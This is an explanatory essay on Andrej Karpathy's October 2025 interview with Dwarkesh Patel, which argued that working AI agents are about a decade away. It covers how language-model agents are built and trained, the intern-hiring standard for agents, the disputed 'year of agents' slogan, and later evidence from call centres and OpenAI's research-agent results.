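# Andrej Karpathy's October 2025 argument that working AI agents are a decade away

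## The interview and the terms needed to follow it

Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher and teacher who helped found OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later ran the AI group at Tesla. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that AI agents did not yet work and that fixing them would take about a decade. An agent, loosely defined, is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as finding and fixing a software bug. Karpathy's estimate was unwelcome because technology companies were already selling agents as working products. He used those products every day and liked them.

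Most people remember the interview for Karpathy's estimate that working AI agents are a decade away. His reasons are spread across almost two and a half hours of conversation, and most of them make sense only to someone who knows roughly how engineers build and train these systems.

### Karpathy and the conversation with Patel

On his website, Karpathy lists a doctorate from Stanford, where he also designed the first course on deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks. The course grew from 150 students in 2015 to 750 in 2017. He was a research scientist and founding member at OpenAI from 2015 to 2017, then Director of AI at Tesla until 2022, where he led the computer vision team for the Autopilot driving system. He returned to OpenAI for a year in 2023. At the time of the interview, he was running an education company, Eureka Labs. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic,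 the maker of the Claude models. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he was to help start a team there that uses Claude to speed up research on training its successors.

His argument draws on two of those jobs. At OpenAI he had worked on an early agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, years before the technology was ready. At Tesla he spent five years watching a system that already gave good demonstrations slowly become something a driver could use. In October 2025 he was working outside the large AI companies. He had no agent to sell, which is a reason to take him seriously, but he also couldn't see those companies' unpublished work, as he admitted when the interview turned to new training methods.

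*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) was published on 17 October, according to its podcast listing. Karpathy recorded the interview a day or two after releasing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small ChatGPT-style chatbot. He had spent a little over a month writing it and had found coding agents of little help, so his complaints about them came from recent experience. The podcaster Rob Wiblin says Karpathy had completely reversed his view two months after the interview, and *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reported that by March 2026 he had stopped writing code by hand.

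In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel first asked Karpathy why he spoke of a decade of agents when others in the industry were calling 2025 the year of agents. Patel then asked what would take a decade, and Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." He said people should think of an agent almost as an employee or an intern. Nobody would give current agents an employee's work, he said, because they aren't intelligent enough, cannot handle enough besides text, cannot operate a computer the way a person does, and do not remember what someone tells them. He estimated that fixing these problems would take about ten years.

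Karpathy finishes this answer within the first two minutes. He describes the deficits more fully half an hour in, explains his doubts about training at around forty minutes, and makes the comparison with self-driving cars after an hour and three quarters.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable parts. It takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Given "She put the kettle on the", a model might give "stove" a probability of 70 per cent and "table" 5 per cent. A program picks one of the candidates, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Repeating this enough times produces a letter, an essay or a computer program.

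A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A toy network that predicts the price of a flat from its floor area could have just one weight, which it multiplies by the area. If the predictions are too low, training raises the weight. An LLM has billions of weights, and Karpathy put the leading models of 2025 at around a trillion. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so someone can talk to a chatbot every day for a year without changing them.

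Pre-training sets most of the weights. Engineers collect an enormous amount of text, largely from the internet, and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. Suppose a page contains the words "water boils at 100 degrees" and the network gives "100" a low probability. An algorithm then nudges the weights to make "100" more likely and moves on to the next token. After trillions of these nudges, the network has picked up many facts, along with general procedures for working with text, such as continuing a pattern after seeing a few examples. Karpathy regards the facts and the procedures as unrelated. The network is still only a very good autocomplete at this point, and a shorter round of training on written conversations turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Karpathy recalled being amazed at how little of this second training it took.

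The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time: the user's request, any accompanying documents, and the model's own output so far. Karpathy compares it to working memory, and compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. In his example, a model asked what happens in a certain chapter of a book will give a roughly right answer. If the user pastes the chapter into the context window, the answer will be much better, even though the weights haven't changed.

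Patel estimated the size of the difference. One version of Meta's Llama 3 model has 70 billion weights and was pre-trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, the network takes up roughly 1.1 trillion bits, or about 0.07 bits for each token of training text. For each token in the context window, the same model keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, some 35 million times as much. Storage is a crude measure of information, and a good part of those 320 kilobytes may be redundant, but the gap is so wide that the general point holds. It matters for agents because anything they learn on the job goes only into the context window.

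Reinforcement learning, or RL, is a later stage of training that works by trial and reward. Karpathy explained it with a maths problem. The model makes a hundred attempts at a solution, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. If three are right, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make every token in those three attempts more likely. This requires a way to check the result but no worked solution for the model to copy, so the model can find methods that no person would have shown it.

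An agent connects an LLM to tools and runs it in a loop. Karpathy named two agents as part of his daily work, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both of which are coding agents. A programmer might ask one of them to fix a sign-up form that rejects email addresses containing a plus sign. A surrounding program places the request and a list of available actions in the context window. The model outputs a request to open the file that checks addresses, and the program adds the file's contents to the window. The model then outputs a corrected line, and the program saves the change and runs the website's tests. One test fails with an error message showing that the form now accepts addresses with no domain name. The program adds the message to the window, the model outputs a second correction, the tests pass, and the loop ends.

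The error message gives the model something concrete to correct itself against, which a half-written legal brief or a slide presentation does not. But if the model misreads an error, the misreading stays in the context window and shapes its next attempt. Karpathy called agents "loopy things" that sometimes go off the rails. When the programmer opens a new session the next morning, the window is empty, so unless someone saved notes, the agent has to learn its way around the website again.

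### The argument in outline

Karpathy never lists his premises in order. Collected from across the interview, they come to roughly this:

1. The right way to judge an agent is as a hire: would you give it the work that you would otherwise give to an employee or an intern?
2. The agents of 2025 fail that test, and they fail it through deficits that one can name. They lack intelligence, they handle little besides text, they cannot use ordinary software through the screen, and they do not learn lastingly from what people tell them.
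3. The training methods known in 2025 will not remove these deficits quickly. Reinforcement learning draws too little from each attempt, and the obvious repairs to it bring troubles of their own.
4. Reliability comes slowly even after a good demonstration. Getting from 90 per cent success to 99 per cent takes about as much work as reaching 90 per cent did, and 99.9 per cent takes as much again.
5. The problems are solvable but hard, so working through them will take about ten years.

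Someone who rejects the hiring test can accept almost everything else on the list and still hold that agents arrived in 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) came close to that position in a post also titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He had declared 2025 the year of agents only a day earlier, and on reading the transcript he noticed that Karpathy was using a different definition. He agreed that agents that learn on the job and replace people were certainly not coming in 2025, but held that coding agents that are good at running tools in a loop were already here.

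The claims about training and reliability concern the speed of progress, so they are the most vulnerable to new developments. A better training method, or a quick climb from 90 per cent reliability to 99.9, would seriously weaken them even if every deficit Karpathy listed was real when he named it. The ten-year estimate does not follow from any of these claims, since hard problems and slow gains in reliability are compatible with five years or twenty. Karpathy said openly that the figure was an intuition, drawn from some fifteen years of watching predictions about AI turn out well or badly. A reader could therefore agree that working agents won't arrive next year without being convinced that they will take a decade.

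### Agents, AGI and the first press reports

The episode's title refers to AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which Karpathy defines as a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better. But the exchange where he gives the decade estimate is about agents, and the term AGI does not come up in it.

A working agent and AGI are, in principle, quite different targets. A good intern cannot do most of the jobs in an economy, but firms hire interns anyway, so an agent could be worth hiring long before anyone built AGI. The gap narrows as employers demand more. An agent that remembers its instructions, works in any software and rarely needs checking would already cover much of what people do at a desk, and Karpathy remarked that most people now leave physical work out of AGI. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspected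 that Karpathy essentially meant AGI when he said "agent". Mowshowitz thought a decade was far too long for agents and less unreasonable for full AGI.

Journalists also differed on whether the decade applied to agents or to AGI. *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025), published in the business magazine Fortune on 20 October, applied it to agents and quoted the opening answer at length. *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025), published in Fortune a day later, applied it to AGI, then discussed the failings of agents as if they belonged to the same forecast. The Economic Times combined the AGI forecast and the criticism of agents in its headline, *AGI is still a decade away, today’s AI agents are slop* (2025).

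Karpathy's word "slop" was repeated outside its original context. He used it while explaining how coding models had handled nanochat, and complained that the industry was pretending the results were amazing. A few sentences later he called the models amazing but said they still needed a lot of work. Roytburg quoted both remarks, but she also credited him with a list of unsolved problems (long-horizon planning, structured reasoning, safe system design) that is hard to match to anything in the transcript. Her article also describes the mood that week, including a comment by the head of one prediction-market firm that if this interview did not burst the AI bubble, nothing would.

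Patel and Karpathy also contributed to the confusion. Patel chose the title, and in a post on X after the interview, which Roytburg quotes, Karpathy wrote that ten years should count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI". He evidently accepted the same figure for agents and AGI. For agents, though, his opening answer is the better guide to what he meant, because there he ties the decade to specific faults, and readers can check whether engineers have fixed them.

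## The standard of an agent you would hire as an intern

Karpathy based his test on Patel's own employees, asking when Patel would rather give their work to Claude or Codex. An employer making that choice is comparing the model, on real work, with a person who can already do it. A model can do well in an exam or a demonstration and still be the worse choice, because the employer also needs the work done next week, in the firm's own software, without someone watching every step.

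Karpathy left price out of the comparison. Many firms would accept a clumsy worker at a hundredth of the usual wage, so an agent can fail his test and still be worth paying for. This was roughly his own view, since he used coding agents every day but would not have hired one as an intern.

Karpathy used the intern as a standard that the agents of 2025 fail to meet, though people often misreport him as comparing agents to unreliable interns. When Patel asked which part of human intelligence the models most lacked, Karpathy answered that "you're not going to hire this thing as an intern". The standard is not especially high, since an intern knows little about the firm, needs supervision and makes mistakes. But a manager can expect an intern to remember a correction after hearing it once, help with any program on the office computer, and take on harder work in August than in June. Most of the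 faults on Karpathy's list are missing abilities that employers take for granted in even their most junior staff.

Later in the conversation he likened Claude Code and Codex to "savant kids" with "perfect memory". He said they can pass PhD-level quizzes but still think like kindergarten or elementary school pupils, though half an hour earlier he had rejected the idea of charting AI progress by level of education. He was referring to memory for training text, saying that a model can recite passages from its sources and memorise a random string after seeing it once or twice. An intern needs a different kind of memory, one that retains a manager's instructions from one day to the next.

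Patel had already tried something like the test on his own work, asking models to rewrite transcripts and pick out clips for the podcast, and the results disappointed him. His friend Andy Matuschak had tried to get them to write good flashcard questions, using worked examples, extra training and document retrieval, but never got cards that satisfied him. These jobs involve only text, so poor image handling cannot explain the failures. Karpathy suggested that prose is less structured than code, but admitted that he had no very good answer. Mowshowitz blamed the users, or the software they had put around the models. He may be right in some of these cases. That would be a problem for the hiring test, since an employer might turn down an agent only because they don't know how to manage it.

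### Looser definitions

A month before the interview, Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a much easier standard: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He had avoided the word for years. He had once collected 211 definitions from Twitter users and used Google's Gemini model to sort them into 13 groups. His definition describes how a system is built, so an engineer can check whether a program meets it by reading the code. It doesn't require lasting memory, because the record of earlier steps is enough to finish the current task. A developer who wants more can add a tool that stores notes.

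Willison's end-of-year review, *2025*, used a slightly higher standard: agents had to do useful work over multiple steps. He had begun the year predicting that agents would not happen, and now judged himself half right. The all-purpose assistant of science fiction had not appeared, but coding and search agents had, and he found them extraordinarily useful. By early December, Claude Code alone had reached an annual revenue rate of a billion dollars. By this standard, 2025 could reasonably be called the year of agents.

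Karpathy said the intern standard was what the AI companies themselves had in mind, and there is some support for that. On 6 October 2025, eleven days before the interview came out, Willison quoted a press pack in which OpenAI defined an agent as a system that works independently on the user's behalf. The definition doesn't go as far as calling an agent an employee, but a customer who reads it could reasonably expect to hand over a job without having to supervise it.

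Willison dislikes the idea of agents as replacements for staff, and his main objection is not on Karpathy's list. He argues that a person can take responsibility for a mistake and learn from it, whereas putting a program on a performance improvement plan makes no sense. If accountability is the standard, better models will not help much, and an agent could do excellent work for years without qualifying as a hire. The objection is stronger against an AI manager than an AI intern. Willison supports it with a 1979 IBM training slide that warns against letting computers make management decisions, which interns don't make. When an intern sends a client the wrong figures, the supervisor answers for it. A supervisor could also answer for an agent's mistakes, provided that checking its work took less time than doing it.

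Suppose a small company wants help matching supplier invoices to bank payments at the end of each month. A program that opens the files, pairs most of the entries and lists the rest is already an agent in Willison's sense, and a competent developer could have built one in 2025. To work independently, as OpenAI put it, the program would have to get the pairings right often enough that the bookkeeper stopped checking each one. An intern would also have to remember in April that one supplier always bills two deliveries together, which the bookkeeper mentioned in March. The intern would have to log in to another supplier's clumsy website to download invoices, and ask about any odd payment before the books close. Two forecasters who agreed on all the facts in October 2025 could therefore have answered "now" and "ten years" because one meant the first kind of agent and the other meant the last.

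### How close an intern comes to AGI

Mowshowitz suspected that Karpathy's "agent" was really AGI. Whether he was right depends on how many jobs the imagined intern must be able to do. An agent that a company would hire only to match invoices is a long way from AGI. But people talk about agents as a general product, and a system that could start as an intern in any office and learn each job the way people do would soon outgrow the role, because every copy could keep learning until it was doing senior work. Karpathy did require agents to retain what they learn, so the objection has some force.

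Karpathy told Patel that he still uses the definition of AGI from OpenAI's early days, though others have made up new ones. That definition covers any economically valuable task, so he regards leaving out physical work as a major concession. He guessed that purely digital knowledge work, the kind someone could do from home, makes up 10 to 20 per cent of the economy, which would still be worth a few trillion dollars in the United States alone.

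Mowshowitz thought Karpathy's guess was far too low. Using figures from one of Anthropic's models, he put pure knowledge work at about a third of jobs, counted half of every mixed job as well, and valued knowledge work at twice the rate of manual work. This gave him roughly 75 per cent of economic value. The figures differ partly because Karpathy counted only jobs that someone could do entirely from home, while Mowshowitz also counted the desk work inside other jobs. Both are rough estimates. But if Mowshowitz's is closer, leaving physical work out of the definition of AGI is a much smaller concession than Karpathy believed, and an agent that offices everywhere would hire would matter to most of the economy.

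### The autonomy slider

Karpathy expected automation to arrive gradually, not in a single step like a hiring decision. He spoke of an "autonomy slider", which moves as software takes over more of a job and people do less of the low-level work. His example was the compiler, a program that turns human-readable code into machine instructions. Programmers once wrote those instructions by hand, but compilers let them move on to larger problems. He saw coding agents as a further step in the same direction.

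Karpathy expected AI in offices to do perhaps 80 per cent of the volume of some kinds of work and pass the other 20 per cent to people, with each person supervising a team of about five AIs. He also expected new companies to sell software for managing these imperfect workers. *OpenAI Cofounder Karpathy Says Great AI Agents Are Still a Decade Away* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) quotes a post he wrote after the interview, in which he said he lived in an "intermediate world" where he wanted to collaborate with LLMs. He complained that the industry was living in a future where autonomous programs write all the code and "humans are useless".

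Software that handles 80 per cent of a call centre's calls would probably replace fewer than 80 per cent of its workers. If 100 people handle 1,000 calls a day and software takes 800 of them, 20 people could handle the rest, provided those calls were no harder than average. They would probably be harder, because the software would pass on the calls it could not resolve. If each took twice as long, the centre would need 40 people, plus some to supervise the software. Cheaper calls might also lead companies to offer more phone support.

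Mowshowitz accepted that some work might pass through the 80/20 split, but he doubted it would stay there. Once the automated part of a job costs almost nothing, he argued, businesses will reorganise to do more of that part and less of the rest. Karpathy had similarly said that society will "refactor" jobs around whatever machines can do, so the two differ mainly over how fast this will happen.

### Call centres and radiology

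Karpathy told Patel that call centre work was the job to watch. Employees repeat similar tasks all day, each taking perhaps ten minutes and ending with a few changes to a database. The work is entirely digital, involves one customer and one set of records at a time, and requires little knowledge of the rest of the company. He reasoned that if agents can replace people anywhere outside programming, they should do so here early. He also expected some companies to move too fast and rehire people, so he would wait a year or two before drawing conclusions.

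Karpathy thought radiology was a bad test. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted that AI would do away with radiologists, and software did become very good at recognising what is in a scan. But radiologists also deal with patients and do many other things related to the image, and Karpathy called the job messy and complicated. Outsource Accelerator quotes Christoph Herpfer, a professor at the Darden School of Business, as saying that the number of radiologists in the United States has risen by 10 per cent in a decade and that there is now a huge shortage.

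Patel wondered whether the shortage was a result of automation. If software does 99 per cent of a job and only a trained specialist can do the rest, the job can't be finished without that specialist, who can charge more until software does the last 1 per cent too and the wage collapses. Karpathy did not think this was happening in radiology. Mowshowitz added that it could happen only where qualified people are scarce, as radiologists are. Call centre workers are much easier to replace, which is another reason to watch them instead of radiologists.

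*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, reported that worldwide headcount was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight showed headcount lower than a year earlier. The decline has therefore lasted two years, but it is small and began before Karpathy's interview. If software were doing four-fifths of the industry's work, headcount would probably have fallen by far more than 5 per cent.

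Call centre employment is still rising in the Philippines, one of the world's largest providers of the service. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports the industry association's count of 1.68 million full-time employees, up 4 per cent. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) covers outsourcing of all kinds, which it puts at about 1.9 million workers and 40 billion US dollars in revenue in 2025, and identifies entry-level jobs as the weak point. An industry association has an interest in good news, and Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, found that employment growth was slowing while export revenue kept rising.

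The global fall and the Philippine rise are compatible if work is moving between countries while software automates some of it. American call centre workers earn about 2,900 dollars a month and Filipino ones between roughly 240 and 1,950, according to Outsource Accelerator. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Fortune in May 2026 that AI helps companies trade labour across borders by making language less of an obstacle. An American who loses a call centre job may therefore have lost it to a Filipino worker with better software, which is impossible to distinguish from automation using headcounts alone.

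Reports from inside the industry fit Karpathy's expectations better than the totals do. *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, 2026) describes AI taking the routine calls and leaving people with harder problems that take longer. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *where will call center workers go*, mentions a few well-known companies that dismissed call centre staff and rehired them soon afterwards. It says this happened because the technology was not ready and customers strongly prefer to talk to a person. The companies had a financial motive to automate, since a call handled by a person costs 2 to 10 dollars and an automated one should cost pennies.

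### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, the month of Karpathy's interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met this goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

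Karpathy would recognise part of OpenAI's definition, since human interns also get well-defined tasks and work under direction, and several days of skilled work is a lot to hand over to a program. But the definition doesn't require a system to remember a correction, or to be the one a manager would choose if a person were also available. A system can meet it by completing enough tasks, even if someone else has to define them and keep repeating the same advice.

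By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. That figure counts hours, so an agent that spends eight hours getting nowhere adds as much as one that finishes the job in the same time. eWeek made the related point that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A smaller detail in the announcement, about office hours, is closer to Karpathy's question. Several teams used to hold office hours where colleagues could get help with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. People who could have gone to a colleague seem to have preferred the agent.

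Over the previous six months, a person still stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Managers step in with interns too, so this alone would not rule out hiring an agent. A better test would be whether the same agent needed less help after three months with the same team, but an average over thousands of separate sessions cannot show that.

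OpenAI published further results on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring a training run is somewhat like call centre work, because both are narrow and repetitive. Inference code is closer to the intricate programming that agents had failed at on Karpathy's own project.

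An employer might hesitate over an intern who finished fewer than half of such assignments alone. But a fair judgement of the 46 per cent requires knowing how human interns at OpenAI do on the same tasks, and they would surely fall well short of 100. The researchers also chose what to delegate. If they gave agents only the work that seemed suitable, the figure overstates the agents' ability, and if they delegated harder work as the agents improved, it understates the progress since March. Even so, a doubling in seven months is fast, and it weakens any claim that agents are stuck below the intern's level. It does not show that OpenAI would hire an agent in place of a person. According to the September announcement, people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

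Karpathy's own language has also changed. In June 2026, a month after he joined Anthropic, he said that Claude in Slack, the workplace messaging service, "joins the team". This is a striking choice of words from someone who knows the earlier models' faults better than most and would not have hired Claude as an intern eight months earlier. But he was describing his new employer's product, which he had no reason to promote in 2025. A team can also add Claude to its Slack without giving up a post or turning down an applicant, whereas in the original question Patel had to choose between the agent and an existing employee.

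## Why he rejected "the year of agents"

Karpathy told Patel that his phrase "the decade of agents" was a reaction to people who called 2025 the year of agents, though he wasn't sure who had said it first. Mowshowitz named Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and added that others had said it too. Several people at OpenAI used this kind of language in late 2024 and 2025, but they were predicting quite different things.

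### Where the slogan came from

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, used a version of the phrase in October 2024, at the time of the company's developer day in San Francisco. OODA Loop reported that he thought 2025 would be the year "that agentic systems finally hit the mainstream". He was predicting how many people would use agents and didn't specify how good the agents would be.

In *Reflections*, a blog post from the first week of January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". He hedged with "may" and "first", so a handful of changed companies would arguably have proved him right.

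At Davos on 21 January, Weil made a more modest prediction. According to Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), he expected ChatGPT to move from answering questions to doing things in the real world, such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations. He said there was "no question" that OpenAI would be able to do that. The phrase "the year of AI agents" appears in the headline but not in any of the remarks Axios quoted.

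Two days later, Brockman posted simply, "2025 is the year of agents." OpenAI released Operator the same day, and the newsletter The Current reproduced his post in its report on the product. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) described it as an agent with its own web browser. In the launch video, which Willison quoted, Altman said agents "can do work for you independently". But Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) pointed out that the demonstrations all involved jobs already easy without AI, like ordering groceries or buying concert tickets.

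In February, Altman wrote that agents would "eventually feel like virtual co-workers". He imagined one that could do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and would be surprisingly bad at some things. Karpathy could have agreed with nearly all of this, since Altman gave no date. In June, Altman wrote that agents able to do "real cognitive work" had arrived in 2025, but his only example was computer code. According to Blockchain.News' *2025 is the Year of AI Agents* (2025), Brockman repeated the "year of agents" slogan on 6 October, eleven days before Karpathy's interview came out.

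Weil's forecast is the earliest of these, and Brockman's wording is closest to the phrase Karpathy was answering. Without Altman's hedges, that phrase could mean anything from people booking restaurant tables through ChatGPT to companies taking on software as staff.

### The June 2025 talk

Karpathy had already rejected "the year of agents" four months before the interview, in a talk at AI Startup School, an event for students run by the startup investor Y Combinator. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) dates the talk to 17 June. In the talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)* (Karpathy, 2025), he said he got "very concerned" when he saw claims that 2025 was the year of agents. "This is the decade of agents," he said. He had just described a faultless ride in a self-driving car in 2013, after which he wrongly assumed that the technology was imminent.

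Many of his listeners were about to start companies, so he turned the point into advice about products. The armour in the *Iron Man* films can extend its wearer's abilities or fly by itself, and he urged them to build products that extend people's abilities for now and leave autonomous ones for later. When he programmed, he asked the AI for small changes. A model could produce a thousand lines of code instantly, but he still had to check them for bugs and security problems, so the extra speed gained him little.

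He also described making MenuGen, an app that turns a photo of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. With AI writing the code, he had a demonstration running on his laptop within hours. The app looked nearly finished, but adding logins, payments and a web address took another week, most of which he spent clicking through settings in a browser. He wanted to know why an agent couldn't do that part.

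Karpathy ended by predicting that software would move along his autonomy slider, from less automation to more, over roughly the next decade. In this version, agents improve steadily over the decade and can be useful long before it ends. He began the October interview the same way, saying that people would be working with agents for a decade and that the agents would get better. But in his next answer he said that fixing the agents' faults would take about that long, which is close to a deadline and much harder to defend than his original retort.

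### Reaching for agents too early

Karpathy argues that AI researchers had tried to build complete agents before and had started too soon. From about 2013 they used reinforcement learning to train neural networks on Atari video games. He counts these systems as early agents because they took actions and received rewards, whereas earlier networks had mostly done single tasks such as labelling images. Games then dominated the field for several years, including at OpenAI, which he calls a misstep. He wanted something more like an accountant and couldn't see how playing games would lead to that.

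His own attempt was part of Universe, an OpenAI project, and used web pages instead of games. He now thinks it was also much too early. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) presented a platform on which an agent carries out tasks on the internet with low-level mouse and keyboard actions. Live websites keep changing, which makes experiments awkward, so the team stored web traffic and used it to build offline copies of the sites. They trained agents partly by behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to copy recorded human actions, and partly by reinforcement learning. They reported that these agents could complete a range of the tasks, but concluded that the gap between agents and humans "remains large" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*).

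Reinforcement learning alone had little chance of success because an untrained agent would almost never complete a task. Suppose that booking a flight takes ten correct actions in a row, and that the agent can choose from 50 actions at each step. An untrained network chooses more or less at random, so its chance of booking the flight is 1 in 50¹⁰, or about 1 in 100,000 trillion. At a million attempts per second, it would need around 3,000 years to succeed once. Reinforcement learning strengthens the actions in successful attempts, so until that first success the network learns nothing and its attempts stay random. An agent on a real website can recover from some wrong clicks, but it also has far more than 50 places to click. In many Atari games, by contrast, random play soon scores a few points.

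Researchers call this the problem of sparse reward. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a notable obstacle to training agents for jobs like booking flights or answering emails, where one mistake can ruin the whole sequence. Karpathy said that an agent mashing the keyboard for rewards will "burn a forest" in computing and never make progress.

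A pre-trained language model starts with much better odds. It has processed a huge amount of text about travel and forms, so if it is told to book a flight from Boston and sees a box labelled "From", it will give a high probability to typing "Boston" there. If it chose correctly 80 per cent of the time at each of the ten steps, about 11 attempts in 100 would succeed, and reinforcement learning would have successes to learn from. Karpathy said his early agents lacked this "power of representation", meaning the internal patterns that let a network connect an instruction with what is on the page. OpenAI returned to the idea once it had language models to build on. A member of the team behind its ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, told The Decoder that the computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2".

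Karpathy went too far when he said that an agent in these conditions "just won't learn". *World of Bits* had some success using human demonstrations. In 2019, *Learning to Navigate the Web* trained an agent without demonstrations by generating simpler practice instructions. The agent achieved a 100 per cent success rate on several difficult World of Bits tasks. The benchmark included forms with up to 100 elements and 14 million possible instructions, but it was still much simpler than an accountant's job.

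Mowshowitz agreed that people had aimed at agents too soon, but he argued that once the groundwork is there, new abilities tend to come quickly and with little extra work. The history of web agents fits his reading at least as well as Karpathy's. *World of Bits* and the ChatGPT agent are eight years apart, but for much of that time the missing piece was a good enough language model, and by 2025 OpenAI had one. The earlier failures therefore show that agents can't arrive before the things they depend on, but not whether anything was still missing in 2025. Karpathy told Patel only that "maybe we're still missing some parts of that stack", so the case for a long wait has to rest on the particular faults he listed.

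### Fundraising and attention

Karpathy also questioned the motives behind the hype. He complained that the industry was overselling its coding models and suggested that "maybe they're trying to fundraise", though he added that he wasn't sure what was going on. Later in the interview, he attributed much of the excitement to fundraising and to people looking for attention online.

People promoting agents had motives to exaggerate. When Brockman posted the slogan, OpenAI was launching Operator for customers who paid 200 dollars a month. Marc Benioff, who was promising a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars, heads Salesforce, a business software company that sells agents.

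But a claim may still be true when the person making it has a motive. OpenAI stood to gain just as much in June, when Altman wrote that agents had changed programming, and he was largely right about that. Incentives matter most when nobody outside the company can check its claims. In January 2025, outsiders had little to go on besides a few demonstrations and the word of executives, so it was sensible to discount the forecasts. By October, a sceptical programmer could spend an afternoon with Claude Code and form an opinion without considering OpenAI's finances.

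The fundraising charge also fits some of the statements better than others. Altman volunteered that agents would need a great deal of supervision, which he would have had little reason to do if he only wanted to impress investors. Such qualifications were missing from a headline and a six-word slogan, but a wish for attention seems a likelier explanation for that than fundraising.

### The case for the slogan

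The best defence of the slogan is that coding agents arrived in 2025. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent both came out that year and were in heavy use by the end of it. Willison had accepted the slogan. Calling a year the year of a technology normally means that the technology has arrived, even if it is unfinished. Few people would deny that 2007 was the year of the smartphone just because the first iPhone had no app store. Karpathy himself used coding agents every day and called them "extremely impressive", which also supports the slogan.

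Karpathy thought the phrase "the year of agents" gave people the wrong idea of how much work remained. He told Patel he was "just reacting to the timelines of the implication". He thought coding agents were useful in particular settings, but were only the start of a long job. Mowshowitz, who expects much faster progress, mostly agreed. He called the slogan premature and "more confusing than helpful", even when applied only to coding. He suggested that 2026 might be the proper year of the agent, when people would start getting a lot of value from agents in a variety of tasks.

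The record outside programming supports Karpathy's doubts. A year after Altman's post, Cal Newport reviewed the predictions in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* and found that no equivalent of Claude Code had appeared for other kinds of work. In one example, the ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. This is only one anecdote, but Weil had said there was no question about agents filling out forms.

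Newport overstates his case in other respects. He says Claude Code and Codex had become good at programming in "previous years", which wrongly assigns the best evidence for a "year of agents" to the years before 2025. He also presents Karpathy as implicitly agreeing with Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, who told Newport that agents built on language models would never deliver what the companies had promised. Karpathy thinks nearly the opposite. He told Patel that the problems were tractable, and he concluded from Universe that engineers should build agents on top of language models.

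Weil's forecast that agents would reach the mainstream in 2025 therefore came true for programmers. Outside software, there was little evidence that agents had changed the output of companies, as Altman had hoped they would. Brockman's version is too vague to judge right or wrong, which is a good reason to dislike it, whatever his motives were.

### Forecasts that people act on

Karpathy's remaining concern was calibration, by which he meant having timelines realistic enough that people wouldn't make bad decisions because of them. He mentioned geopolitics in particular. A government that expects digital workers within a year might rush into a confrontation over computer chips, and a student with the same expectation might drop a programming course. Karpathy still described himself as optimistic, and said that working with agents as they improved was "going to be wonderful".

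"The decade of agents" may not meet this standard any better than the slogan it replaced. It comes with no probabilities, and a minister who heard it in October 2025 could easily have concluded that nothing much would happen before 2035. Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within a couple of months, so anyone who had planned around his remarks would have been badly prepared for 2026, at least in software. His advice in June was more useful because it made sense whether working agents were three years away or ten. He told founders to keep a person checking the work and to design products that could hand more of it to the models as they improved.

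## Multimodality and computer use

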